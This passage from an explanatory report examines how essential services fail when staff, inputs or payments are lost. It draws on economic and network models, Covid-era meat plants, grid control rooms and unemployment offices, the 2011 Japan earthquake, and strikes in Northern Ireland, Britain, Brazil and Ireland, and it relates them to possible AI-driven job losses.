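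Its results for single industries were less accurate, with an average error of 13.5 percentage points in the original forecast and 11.8 in the updated version. The updated model put car production at about 63 per cent of its normal level, when the actual figure was slightly above 20 per cent. It put air transport at about half its normal level, when the actual figure was 3 per cent. Part of the error for cars came from assuming that imports never ran short. The same assumption would be a serious weakness in a model of a utility that relies on imported chemicals or spare parts.

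In a second test, Alleman, Schoors and Baetens (2023), in *Validating a dynamic input-output model*, compared the model with 115 sets of Belgian figures on output, revenue, employment and trade between firms. Its results were off by 4.71 percentage points on average. The researchers had adjusted several settings to fit those same figures, so this was an easier test than the British forecast. But the version that treated every input as critical fitted worst of those they tried, which supports separating critical inputs from the rest.

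Neither test shows how well the model would predict a failure of payments or utilities. According to a table in Alleman and colleagues, the original model assumed that lockdown would remove no workers from electricity, water supply or banking. That was reasonable for a lockdown, since governments let these services keep working. The model's success is therefore evidence about factories and restaurants, and much weaker evidence about a waterworks that has lost its operators.

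### What happens with smaller stocks

The model is still useful for experiments that no government would try on a real economy. Pichler and colleagues reran the lockdown with every industry's stocks cut in half. When they used the survey's critical inputs, the drop in output kept growing as stocks ran out, until the indirect losses were about as large as the direct ones. Halving the stocks made almost no difference when they assumed that any input could replace any other. Lean stocks are therefore most dangerous for industries with a few inputs that nothing can replace. Most utilities fit that description, which is a reason to worry about just-in-time supply even when it works well for years.

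Pichler and colleagues also ran the model with a disruption to one industry at a time. Repair and installation made up less than half a per cent of the economy, yet removing 80 per cent of its capacity cut total output to about half its normal level within a month. The same loss in "other services", an industry several times larger, reduced output by only 6 per cent. The result for repairs is probably exaggerated, because firms can often put off maintenance for a month or patch a machine themselves. Even so, it shows that a lot of output could depend on a small group of workers whom few people think of as infrastructure.

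In some model runs, letting a few industries reopen reduced total output. The reopened industries needed inputs that closed industries were still making in small amounts, and they took some of those inputs away from firms that had been using them. Recovery after a large failure may therefore depend on which services restart together as well as how soon each one can restart.

### Sudden collapse and improvisation

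Some physicists ignore prices and quantities and look only at connections. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that need each other to function. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), the idea came from Italy's 2003 blackout, where one network consisted of power stations and the other of communications equipment.

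The model begins by removing some power stations at random. Any communications equipment that depended on them fails too. Some of the remaining equipment is now cut off from the main part of its network, so it counts as failed and brings down the power stations that relied on it. Failures keep passing between the two networks until no more follow.

A single random network keeps a large working core as long as each point has more than one link on average. Two networks that depend on each other need an average of at least 2.445, so a network with an average of two links per point would survive alone but collapse if it were paired with another like it. A single network shrinks gradually as points fail, whereas an interdependent pair can collapse completely after losing only a few more points. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, explain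 that at the tipping point each failure initially causes one more on average. If each causes fewer than that, the cascade tends to die out, and if each causes more, it tends to grow.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few well-connected hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures but make a pair of linked networks more fragile. This is probably because a hub in one network can depend on a poorly connected point in the other. For instance, a bank's main data centre might rely on one local substation.

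These models leave out time, which amounts to setting every buffer in the order-of-failure formula to zero. When an input fails, everything that depends on it fails immediately. The models are therefore better at showing whether a system could collapse than when it would, or which service would fail first.

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar worry by studying accidents. His "normal accident" theory holds that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have major failures, however careful their managers are. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that staff have no time to stop a fault from spreading. In the formula, this is a chain of short buffers. Complexity adds dependencies that nobody has noticed, so the plan may omit the chain that is actually shortest. Perrow's theory is a reason to expect surprises,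 but it can't predict which service will fail or how soon.

The main objection to all of these models is that people adapt when things break. Grid controllers reroute power, shops take cash, and hospitals borrow supplies from each other. Alleman and colleagues found signs of this in Belgium, where the model overestimated the fall in trade between firms in the second quarter of 2020 by about 11 percentage points. They suggest that firms were still filling old orders and honouring contracts, and that delayed payments may have helped. In the worked example, if delivery companies agreed to wait a week for payment instead of a day, it would have much the same effect as a bigger battery.

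The models differ mainly in how much improvisation they allow. Ford's model allows too much, and the network models allow none. Most real services fall somewhere in between, depending largely on their staff, since rerouting water or running a depot without its software takes someone who knows the system well. A utility that had let its most experienced operators go would lose part of its ability to improvise along with their ordinary labour. Its failures would then look more like those in the pessimistic models, even if its pumps, pipes and stocks had not changed.

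## What the pandemic showed about goods, utility staff and benefit payments

The Covid-19 pandemic is the closest thing on record to a test of what happens when essential services suddenly lose staff while demand for them changes. US meat plants, power control rooms and unemployment offices all faced some version of this between 2020 and 2022, with very different results. Pork plants lost almost half their capacity within a month and recovered it in less than two more months. Electricity and water kept running almost everywhere. Unemployment offices fell behind within weeks, and several were still making late payments in 2025.

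### Meat plants without workers

The pork closures began on 6 April 2020, when a major plant in Iowa shut temporarily because the virus had kept too many workers at home. US pork plants reached their low point 23 days later, on 29 April, when they were using 53.9 per cent of their capacity, according to Department of Agriculture economists quoted in Farm Policy News' *A Closer Look at U.S. Meat Production from USDA's Economic Research Service* (2020). The industry was back at full output by 20 June, just over seven weeks after the low, according to *Cattle and Hogs*, an analysis by Farmer Mac, a company that finances US farm loans.

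Estimates of the recovery vary with the baseline used. In June the Department of Agriculture put meat plants at 95 per cent of their average 2019 level. Steve Kay, who edits a cattle trade newsletter, calculated that beef and pork plants were using about 88 per cent of their total capacity. Both figures come from Food Business News' *USDA meatpacking facilities working at 95% of average capacity from 2019*. Both can be right because plants seldom run at full capacity, even in a good year.

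The losses were worse because a few plants were very large. The Smithfield plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which closed on 12 April, could slaughter 19,500 hogs a day, or 4 per cent of the US total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Disrupts U.S. Meat Supply; Producer Prices Tumble*. The Tyson plant in Waterloo, Iowa, was slightly larger and employed 3,000 people.

Plant closures caused only part of the drop in slaughter. An analyst quoted by the Texas Farm Bureau said that closed plants had removed up to 20 per cent of pork capacity and 10 per cent of beef capacity, but hog and cattle slaughter had each fallen by 30 per cent or more from their March highs. Some of the difference came from plants that stayed open but slowed their lines so that workers could stand further apart, which a count of open and closed plants would not have shown.

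Demand had changed as well. Restaurants closed and people bought more of their meat in shops, which would probably have emptied some shelves even if every plant had been fully staffed. But the Congressional Research Service found that livestock prices were falling in April 2020 because meatpackers wanted fewer animals, whereas a rush of shoppers alone should have raised prices. Cattle ready for slaughter backed up in feedlots. Lost restaurant sales explain part of the fall in prices, but the shortage of meat in shops at the same time shows that the bottleneck was in the plants.

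Chicken was the main exception. Chicken production in April was only 2 per cent lower than a year earlier, compared with falls of 11 per cent for pork and 21 per cent for beef, according to the trade publication Feedstuffs. Shoppers who couldn't find beef could usually buy something else.

Hog slaughter reached its low point a day after President Trump signed an order that declared meat plants critical infrastructure and reduced their owners' legal liability. The order may have helped, but infected workers were also recovering, and plants were installing protective equipment. Most of these workers still had jobs to return to and already knew how to do them. Padilla found in *COVID-19 Affected Hog Slaughter Volumes in 2020* that slaughter exceeded its 2019 level in five of the next seven months, so the plants had enough spare capacity to work through at least some of the backlog.

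### Car chips and a shift in demand

Carmakers ran short of computer chips mainly because demand shifted. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders, and chip factories sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Car sales recovered sooner than carmakers expected, but by then the factories were busy with other orders.

Chip buyers' stocks were far too small to cover the gap. The median buyer held 40 days' stock in 2019 and less than five days' in 2021, according to a survey of more than 150 companies described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*. A chip takes around three months to make, so a buyer with five days' stock would run out long before a replacement order could be made.

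Chip factories had little slack either. They had been running at more than 90 per cent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government Survey*. Fires, storms, energy shortages and Covid shutdowns then hit some of them while demand was still rising. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported in January 2022 that carmakers had built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, which some analysts believed had cost more than $210 billion in revenue. The industry expected the shortage to last at least another six months. The lack of chips forced some car plants to stop production and send workers home.

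Meat plants recovered when their workers came back, but chipmakers had to add capacity, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A utility that has to train new operators is in much the same position as carmakers waiting for chips, because neither can get what it needs quickly at any price.

### How supplier losses spread after Japan's earthquake

The pandemic affected almost every company at once, so it is hard to separate the losses caused by failed suppliers from those caused by sick staff or lost customers. Losses from failed suppliers are easier to estimate for the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan in March 2011. The four worst-hit prefectures accounted for only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, and most companies elsewhere had no damage of their own.

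Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used a credit-reporting agency's records of who bought from whom. They had sales figures for 750,237 firms, including 20,861 in the disaster area, and counted how many links separated each firm outside the area from those inside it. A direct customer of a firm in the disaster area was one link away, that customer's customers were two links away, and so on. They then left out every firm in the four prefectures and compared the sales growth of linked firms with that of firms in the same prefecture and industry that were at least five links away.

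In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for direct customers of firms in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower for those firms' direct suppliers. It was 2.1 points lower for customers four links away and 1.0 point lower for suppliers four links away. Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 points more slowly than firms in the rest of the country. On average, buying from a firm in the disaster area therefore reduced sales growth about as much as being there, though the comparison groups were not the same.

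The linked firms had not been growing more slowly before the earthquake. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real network of suppliers with a random one, the effect almost vanished. They also checked whether power cuts could explain the effect by looking at firms in western Japan, which largely escaped the electricity shortage because its grid runs at a different frequency from the east's and little power can move between them. Those firms showed a similar pattern. The loss for direct customers was smaller, at 2.3 points, among firms with only one plant, which suggests the main estimate may include some larger companies with damaged plants of their own.

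Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimated cut was 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled it.

Activity on roads and railways and at ports was largely back to normal by the end of March. Electricity took much longer, and large users in the north-east and around Tokyo had to cut their consumption by 15 per cent that summer. Industrial output in the four prefectures fell by more than 40 per cent at first and was still about 3.5 per cent below its old level a year later. But the figures for linked firms are annual, so they can't show how many days a customer kept going before it ran short, which Pichler and colleagues tried to estimate with their day-by-day model.

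### Why power and water mostly kept running

On 23 March 2020, 37 employees of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the state's grid operator, moved into trailers at its two control centres to protect the control rooms from COVID-19. They stayed for eight weeks. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers, all volunteers who had tested negative. The crew at one centre worked nights and the crew at the other worked days, so an infection in one crew was unlikely to spread to the other.

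The organisation had a pandemic plan ready, although it had not needed one in more than 20 years of operation, according to NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). It had also arranged a form of mutual aid in which two local utilities, Consolidated Edison and National Grid, would help run the grid if the virus reached both control rooms, as Northey and Iaconangelo reported in *We Have Never Done This* (2020). Critical staff at Des Moines Water Works, in Iowa, also lived on site, in campers.

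Other grid operators kept their shifts apart without having all staff live on site. According to Power Magazine, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, used 12-hour shifts, separate entrances and handovers without face-to-face contact. One of the more desperate ideas in PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* was a "dirty" control room, where infected operators without symptoms could keep working. That PJM considered this suggests its operators were hard to replace.

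Isolating control-room operators was practical because there were so few of them. A control centre can house 31 operators in trailers, but Tyson could not have done the same for 3,000 workers in Waterloo. Operators were also used to working 12-hour days together in a small room. Governments allowed utilities to keep working, and demand for electricity fell. New York's daily peak dropped to an unusually low level of around 15,000 megawatts, although operators then had to stop the voltage from rising too far.

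New York's experience shows that two isolated crews could keep the grid running for at least eight weeks. It doesn't show how long recovery would take if a control room lost all its staff, because none did. The same plan would not help if operators had resigned or the employer had cut their jobs, since it protected people who were already trained and willing to volunteer.

The pandemic also threatened the supply of carbon dioxide, which some waterworks use to control the acidity of drinking water. Some US ethanol plants sell the gas, and in the spring of 2020 many ethanol plants shut or slowed down because people were driving less and buying less fuel. No widespread loss of drinking water followed, but a waterworks could easily leave this kind of dependency out of its plans.

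**Unpaid bills** were a slower threat. Many US states and utilities stopped disconnecting households that couldn't pay, which kept their power and water on but left the utilities to carry the debt.

Suppose a hypothetical water company normally collects and spends $10 million a month and has $12 million in cash. If a tenth of its bills go unpaid, it loses $1 million a month and its cash lasts a year. If a quarter go unpaid, the cash lasts less than five months. A real company could borrow or put off repairs, but a pump that is overdue for maintenance may fail when the company can least afford a new one.

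During the pandemic, relief payments helped many households keep up with their bills, and the federal government set up a programme to help poorer households with water debts. Arrears are therefore more dangerous when incomes stay low and benefits arrive late.

### How unemployment offices fell behind

US states run unemployment insurance under federal oversight. The Department of Labor expects them to make at least 87 per cent of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state.

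In the week ending 7 March 2020, 211,000 people filed new unemployment claims. Two weeks later the figure was 3.3 million, nearly five times the previous record, set in 1982, according to The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid-Off Workers*. It reached 6.87 million in the week ending 28 March, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020). The Kansas unemployment office received 12.5 million phone calls in April, according to Pandemic Oversight's *Key Insights*, a federal review of 16 states. That was more than four calls for every resident.

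State unemployment offices were already short of staff when the pandemic began, and their administrative funding was at its lowest in fifty years. Congress then asked states to set up three new programmes. By the end of March, states had paid only 14 per cent of claims. The share had risen to 47 per cent by the end of April, according to The Century Foundation's *Unemployment Payouts Accelerated*.

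Old software was one reason for the delays. Many state systems ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and had been patched for decades. Workers in one state had to keep five windows open to process a single claim. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that, after the relief law passed, states took an average of 25 days to start paying a new weekly supplement to people already on benefits, 38 days to start paying the self-employed and gig workers, and 50 days to start paying extended benefits to people who had used up their entitlement. States with modern systems started significantly faster, according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021).

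Hiring more staff did not prevent late benefit payments. In the six states that the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024) covers in detail, average staffing rose from 873 positions in April 2020 to 2,060 in June, but five of the six still considered it insufficient. Between April 2020 and September 2021 they made only 70 per cent of first payments within 21 days, and in the worst quarter only 51 per cent. New staff could not decide difficult claims until they had learned both the law and the software. The Century Foundation repeats a story from Jennifer Pahlka's book on government technology, in which a claims processor with seventeen years' service kept apologising for being "the new guy".

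A backlog also lasts much longer than the surge that caused it. Suppose an office that can process 20,000 claims a week receives 60,000 a week for four weeks, then 15,000 a week. The backlog reaches 160,000 and then shrinks by only 5,000 a week, so clearing it takes another 32 weeks. If newly trained staff double the office's capacity eight weeks after the surge ends, the backlog is gone about five weeks later. Recovery time depends mostly on the office's spare capacity after the surge, and an office funded for normal times has very little.

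First payments were similarly delayed nationwide. About 7 per cent of people receiving their first payment in January 2020 had waited more than three weeks. That share rose to about half in the summer of 2020 and was still 38 per cent in June 2021, NBC Chicago reported. In Georgia, half of payments arrived in less than three weeks, but about 37,400 people waited more than 120 days for their first one, according to the state audit *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*.

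States gave up some of their checks on claims to pay people sooner. The programme for the self-employed initially let applicants certify their own eligibility, without proof of income or identity. Forty per cent of states in the inspector general's sample skipped required comparisons with other databases. The Labor Department let states reassign staff from measuring payment errors to processing claims.

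Criminals took advantage of this, often with stolen identities. One person's Social Security number was used in 29 states to collect more than $220,000. Errors of all kinds, including fraud, rose from 9.2 per cent of payments in the 2020 fiscal year to 18.9 per cent in 2021, according to *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department thought this was too high. An earlier estimate by its inspector general, cited in AEI's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting*, was $76 billion.

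States responded with identity checks, which also slowed honest claims. A person had to review each suspicious claim, and the states' administrative budgets did not grow to cover the work. As a result, the fraud continued to delay payments after the surge in claims had ended.

### Benefit offices in 2025 and 2026

New York made 93 per cent of its first unemployment benefit payments within 21 days in the last quarter of 2019. In the first half of 2025 the figure was 64 per cent, and only six states were slower, according to Rock (2025), in *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’*. North Carolina made 28 per cent of first payments late between July 2024 and November 2025, judged against a 14-day standard, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up*. The state has not met the federal standard since 2011, so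 the pandemic can't be the whole explanation there.

Michigan did better on speed. It made 89 per cent of first payments within 21 days in 2025, but its improper payment rate was 21 per cent, against a federal limit of 10 per cent, according to Michigan Business Network.

Massachusetts had a crisis in benefit payments without a surge in unemployment. In May 2025 it introduced a new computer system to make payments faster and fraud easier to catch. *Massachusetts set out to modernize its unemployment insurance system* (Wolman and Lisinski, 2026) reports that the state made about three-quarters of first payments within 35 days in April. The share fell to 69 per cent in May and to 42 per cent in September, the worst month since records began in 1997. The new software flagged many more possible problems in people's applications, just as training took staff away from resolving them. Appeals awaiting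 a decision rose from just under 2,000 in April to 9,631 in August.

By December the share was back to nearly 74 per cent, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Despite improvement, Mass. unemployment system remains one of the worst*. The office took about four months to reach its worst point and three to return to its earlier level. That level was well below the federal target of 93 per cent within 35 days. The state closed its call centres on Fridays so that staff could process claims, and began hiring more people to decide them.

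The monthly figures may exaggerate the fall and the delay in recovering. They count a claim only when the first payment goes out, so an office that clears many old claims looks slower for a while. A spokesman for the Massachusetts agency made this point and said its backlog had been larger in early 2025, when the official figures looked better. The counting method doesn't account for the rise in appeals, or for claimants who had waited five months for any money.

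Massachusetts is a useful warning because benefit offices are usually advised to replace old software. The inspector general's finding that modern systems paid faster in 2020 can still be right, since a new system may be quicker once it has been running for a while. But the months just after the change are a bad time for a wave of job losses, and during a rapid AI transition an office could easily face a software change and a surge in claims at once.

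National progress has been slow. Improper payments were still 14.9 per cent of the total in fiscal 2025, according to *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (Miller, 2026). GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) noted that the Labor Department had not finished its plan to transform the system or shown that it was measuring how well states' computers performed. The department had told GAO in April that it was reassessing its approach. *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) found that states still faced a higher risk of fraud.

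Funding is falling in some places where it needs to rise. Claims in Maryland rose from 1.2 million to 1.4 million in 2025, and the state still had backlogs in processing and appeals. But its proposed budget for running the programme in fiscal 2027 was 29.5 per cent lower than the year before, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Department of Labor*. A surge on the scale of 2020 would probably overwhelm many state benefit offices again, and a much smaller one might overwhelm those that already pay late.

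### A sudden shock, met with public money

Job losses from AI may not arrive as suddenly as those of 2020. In Georgia, new claims rose to about 716,000 within two months at the start of the pandemic. In the Great Recession, which began in late 2007, they took 14 months to peak at 76,000. A benefit office could handle the slower rise much more easily if it started hiring early. But the speed of the 2020 shock made the emergency obvious. Congress passed its main relief law on 27 March, less than a week after the first week of record claims ended. A gradual rise in claims could go on for months before anyone agreed on the cause or voted extra money, a delay Liu calls observational lag.

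Many of the job losses in 2020 were also temporary. New unemployment claims had dropped below a million a week by early August, according to GAO, as businesses reopened and recalled some of their workers. If AI permanently replaced those jobs, fewer people would return to work, and many would eventually use up their unemployment benefits. Demand would then shift to other kinds of support and to retraining, where Levy Yeyati expects a shortage of places.

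The scale of public spending matters most for the utilities' good record. According to GAO, Congress had provided about $2.6 trillion through four relief laws by the end of July 2020, and unemployment programmes paid out about $878 billion between April 2020 and September 2022. The benefits reached many people late, but they let households buy food and pay at least some of their bills while out of work. A government whose tax revenue was falling permanently might not be able to sustain spending on that scale for long.

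Utilities also still had their trained staff at the start of 2020. New York could put one crew on days and another on nights because it employed enough operators for both. If it had already automated half of those jobs, it might have run just as well in February but would have had no second crew to send to the trailers in March.

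## What strikes showed about withdrawn labour

Strikes show which services depend on people, because trained staff stop working while the equipment remains undamaged. In past strikes, electricity began to fail within hours, and fuel and fresh food ran short within a week. Yet Ireland managed for more than six months with most of its banks shut.

### Power stations in Northern Ireland, 1974

At six in the evening on 14 May 1974, the Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant loyalists, announced a general strike against Northern Ireland's new power-sharing government of Protestant and Catholic parties. Four-hour power cuts began at seven the next morning, and several factories had closed for lack of electricity by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

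Electricity was failing before the strike had much support. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* records that many people went to work as usual that morning and began to leave only around lunchtime, some after workplace meetings and others after threats. But a factory without power had to send its workers home whatever they thought of the strike, which gave a few power-station workers influence over everyone else.

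Other services followed over the next two weeks. On day 2, farmers dumped milk and fresh food was not reaching shops. By day 3, filling stations couldn't pump petrol for much of the day because their pumps needed electricity, and postal deliveries had stopped after threats to staff. The government made special arrangements to get welfare payments to claimants. Some shops reported panic buying on day 5. On day 6, power stations generated about a third of their normal output, and people were asked to use telephones only in an emergency. Gas pressure dropped in Belfast on day 13. The government fell on day 14, and people began returning to work on day 15.

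The strikers were very hard to replace. Managers and technicians at the power stations opposed the strike, but ministers learned on day 4 that the Army could not run the stations on its own. About 40 per cent of staff at the Coolkeeragh station, near Derry, were still reporting for work on day 7, according to Phoenix in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*. However, the commerce minister, John Hume, had heard that strikers would shut the Ballylumford station completely if the government let those staff work.

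Output might have fallen below a third if the strikers had wanted it to. The Irish News reports that Ballylumford avoided a total shutdown only because the council reached an agreement with the electricity service. The council also published a list of essential services that could continue and issued permits for petrol. When the Army took over 21 petrol stations on day 13, the council withdrew this help and threatened to close Ballylumford at midnight. A power company whose operators resigned would have nobody to make such an agreement with, although it would probably lose them more gradually.

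### Fuel and food in Britain and Brazil

The British fuel protests of September 2000 needed even fewer people. About 200 farmers and hauliers met at a Welsh livestock market on 7 September and decided to picket the Stanlow oil refinery over fuel taxes. Their vehicles blocked the road for only six hours. Doherty, Paterson and colleagues, in *Explaining the Fuel Protests*, attribute the loss of deliveries mainly to tanker drivers' reluctance to cross picket lines. Oil companies and unions reported 183 cases of intimidation, though police made only two arrests during the September protest. The refineries had fuel and the tankers worked, but few drivers would make deliveries.

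Filling stations held little stock. Some relied on up to three tanker deliveries a day, according to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report cont'd*, and motorists worsened the shortages by filling up early. Brazil's truckers caused similar shortages in May 2018, when they stopped work and blocked roads over the price of diesel.

| Service | Britain, from 7 September 2000 | Brazil, from 21 May 2018 |
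|---|---|---|
| Filling stations | Panic buying on day 3; about half shut by day 6 | Nearly all those contacted in Rio de Janeiro short of fuel by day 4 |
| Food | Some shops out of bread and milk by day 7 | Some vegetables missing from a Rio supermarket on day 4; rationing by day 6 |
| Hospitals | Non-urgent operations cancelled by day 7 | Some operations suspended by day 8 |
| Car factories | Within a week of stopping when the blockades ended | Several stopped on day 3 |
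| Recovery | First fuel deliveries on day 9; warning on day 10 of up to two more weeks' wait | Most airports resupplied by day 12, with queues remaining at filling stations |

The British dates come mostly from Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report*. Car factories lasted longer in Britain probably because lorries could keep delivering parts until they ran low on diesel. In Brazil the lorries themselves stopped. According to Bloomberg's *Trucker Strike Strangles Brazil for Fourth Day on Fuel Price* (2018), General Motors, Honda and Toyota halted production for lack of parts and had trouble getting finished cars to dealers.

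Food shortages in Britain came from both missed deliveries and a rush of shoppers. The grocery chain Spar said its food sales had risen by 300 per cent. Some hospital staff couldn't drive to work, a dependence on fuel that a list of the hospitals' suppliers would not have shown. A hospital in Hull reportedly ran out of stitches. Public Finance's *Crisis for fuel-starved services* (2000) reports that most ambulance services were answering only emergency calls by the time the health secretary put the National Health Service on red alert on 13 September.

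These services lost much of their routine work before they lost their emergency work, partly because the protesters had agreed to let fuel through for emergency services. The government also ordered deliveries to priority filling stations. Banks reported no serious interruptions after the government put their cash vans on the priority list, according to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report final and conclusion*.

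Refilling Britain's fuel tanks took longer than emptying them. The Independent quoted an industry estimate that filling stations needed an extra 400 million litres to return to normal, when tankers usually delivered 100 million a day. If tankers had delivered a quarter more than usual and motorists had bought only their normal amounts, supplying the extra fuel would have taken 16 days. Motorists with empty tanks were likely to buy more, which would have delayed the recovery further. *Travel Behaviour of Car Users During the UK Fuel Crisis*, by Chatterjee and Lyons, cites a national poll which found that 29 per cent of people with a car had run so low on petrol that they had to stop using it.

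In Brazil the shortages reached airports and some utilities. By day 4 of the strike, Brasília's airport accepted only planes with enough fuel to take off again. By day 6, eleven airports had run out of fuel and the government was urging people to limit their water use, according to Valley News' *In Brazil, a Truckers' Strike Brings Latin America's Largest Economy to a Halt* (2018). Brasil de Fato reported that 16 thermal power stations in Rondônia state were rationing energy. A utility can therefore run short when drivers it doesn't employ stop work, even if all its own staff are working.

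Some operations that relied on lorries continued for days. By day 4, the port of Santos had received almost no lorries for three days, but its workers were still loading ships normally, according to Jamaica Observer (2018). Fresh food had much less of a buffer. Brasília's main food market usually received more than 3,000 lorries a day but received fewer than 50 on day 5, The Intercept (2018) reported. Many chickens and pigs also died when feed ran out, according to Congresso em Foco's *Queda de Parente, desabastecimento, inquéritos* (2018).

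McKinnon (2011), in *Life without Trucks*, estimated what would happen if every lorry in the UK stopped. After five days, shops would have run out of most groceries, nearly all factories would have closed, and hospitals would have suspended all non-urgent surgery. Half the country's cars would have no fuel. Bank branches and cash machines would also run short of cash, which travels by road. McKinnon left out panic buying, so shortages might come sooner. But no strike has stopped every lorry, and the Brazilian and British shortages were patchy even after a week.

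### Ireland without most of its banks, 1970

A pay dispute closed Ireland's main banks, the Associated Banks, from 1 May to 17 November 1970. They held about 60 per cent of deposits and ran the main cheque-clearing system. Payments between banks stopped almost completely, yet the Confederation of Irish Industry heard of no firm that had to halt production, according to Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*.

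People kept writing cheques during the closure. Normally the recipient pays a cheque into a bank, which collects the money from the writer's account. Now recipients had to keep the cheques and hope they would clear once the banks reopened, so each cheque was in effect a loan with no repayment date. Norman and Zimmerman (2016), in *The cheque republic*, put the total at about ten million cheques, worth more than £3 billion.

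Cheques also kept cash moving. If a factory paid a worker £20 by cheque, a grocer with plenty of cash could give the worker £20 for it. The worker could then spend the cash in local shops, while the grocer kept the cheque as a claim on the factory. Without arrangements like this, cash would have piled up in shops while factories struggled to pay wages. Even so, The Irish Times' *Bank strike leaves firms paying price for cash shortage* reported that cash for wages was becoming scarce within three weeks.

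Some cheques passed through several hands. Ireland's central bank thought this was rare, but Krueger points out that even a small share of such cheques could have covered many payments. If only 10 per cent of cheques changed hands repeatedly, and each covered nine payments, they would account for half of all payments by cheque.

The economist Antoin Murphy attributed the system's success to how much people knew about each other. *We Can All Get By Quite Well Without Banks* (Common Dreams, 2015) describes how Ireland's 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops took over part of the banks' work. A publican knew which regulars had steady jobs and paid their debts. One publican near Dublin held cheques for thousands of pounds but refused to take them from strangers. Murphy's explanation doesn't cover every case, since staff at the Dunnes store chain cashed cheques for people who were mostly strangers to them.

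Ireland had other advantages. People expected the closure and withdrew cash beforehand. Some smaller banks stayed open, the government paid wages and pensions in cash, and British pounds were widely accepted. Nobody doubted that the closed banks were solvent, so a cheque from someone with money in an account was still likely to clear.

#### How long could the cheques have lasted?

Krueger argues that the system would have broken down if the banks had stayed closed much longer. To avoid trouble when they reopened, each person or firm needed to satisfy this condition:

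`(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W`

R is the value of the cheques they had received, and f is the share of R that would bounce. D is the money frozen in their bank account, C is their cash, and O is the overdraft they could expect. The cheques that would clear, plus D, C and O, had to cover W, the value of the cheques they had written. As the closure went on, W kept growing while D and O stayed about the same.

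For example, a shop receives £2,000 in cheques each month and writes £2,000 of its own. It has £1,000 in the bank, an expected overdraft limit of £500 and no spare cash. If 5 per cent of the cheques it receives are bad, it loses £100 a month and can cover its losses for 15 months. If 10 per cent are bad, it can cover them for only seven and a half months. The shopkeeper cannot know how many are bad until the banks reopen.

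In a central bank survey, about 60 per cent of retailers either didn't know how far they would have kept accepting cheques if the closure had lasted much longer or would have accepted them only for a limited time. It also became harder to judge whether a cheque was good. A wage cheque from a plumber, for instance, increasingly depended on whether the plumber's customers would honour their own cheques.

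Researchers disagree about how much harm the closures did, and even about what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman write that Murphy found no evidence of damage to retail sales in 1970. Krueger reports significant falls in two of the seven months Murphy studied. *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, revised February 2026) says that Murphy found retail sales significantly below their expected level during the strikes.

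Horgan and colleagues studied an earlier strike, which closed 829 of Ireland's 836 commercial bank branches for three months in 1966. National output grew by 0.8 per cent that year, compared with an average of 4 per cent a year from 1961 to 1965. Electricity production fell by 8.6 per cent in the first month. Most indicators were worse early in the strike than later, which suggests that people adapted. Other strikes also hurt the economy in 1966, so the bank closures probably did not cause the whole slowdown. But the evidence makes it hard to say that Ireland managed without banks without much economic harm.

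The 1970 bank closure did harm that national totals might not show. One builder who employed ten people said he would have hired thirty if he had not spent half of each week looking for cash to pay wages. After reopening, the banks took until February 1971 to clear the backlog.

Shoppers today would find it harder to improvise in this way. A cheque is a written promise that a shop can accept and hold without contacting a bank, but an ordinary card or app payment needs the bank's approval first. Few people now carry cheque books, and a supermarket cashier or online seller knows much less about customers than an Irish publican did. Sweden's offline card payments are meant for short data failures, not for months without banks. Shops could still keep written accounts for customers they knew, but during a wave of job losses they would have more reason to doubt that those customers could pay later.

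### When workers resist automation

A dispute over automation can stop a service before the automation has replaced anyone. In 2002, port employers on the US West Coast wanted to introduce scanners and share cargo data electronically, which would reduce the need for dock clerks to enter information by hand. The dockworkers' union wanted its members to have the jobs the technology created. As talks failed, employers accused the union of a deliberate slowdown and locked its members out of 29 ports.

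The lockout lasted about ten days, until President George W. Bush obtained a court order to reopen the ports. Within a week, the lockout had stopped production at NUMMI, a California car factory that relied on imported parts. More than 200 ships were waiting by the end, and clearing the backlog took weeks. The two sides then agreed that employers could bring in the technology but would protect the jobs of the clerks it affected.

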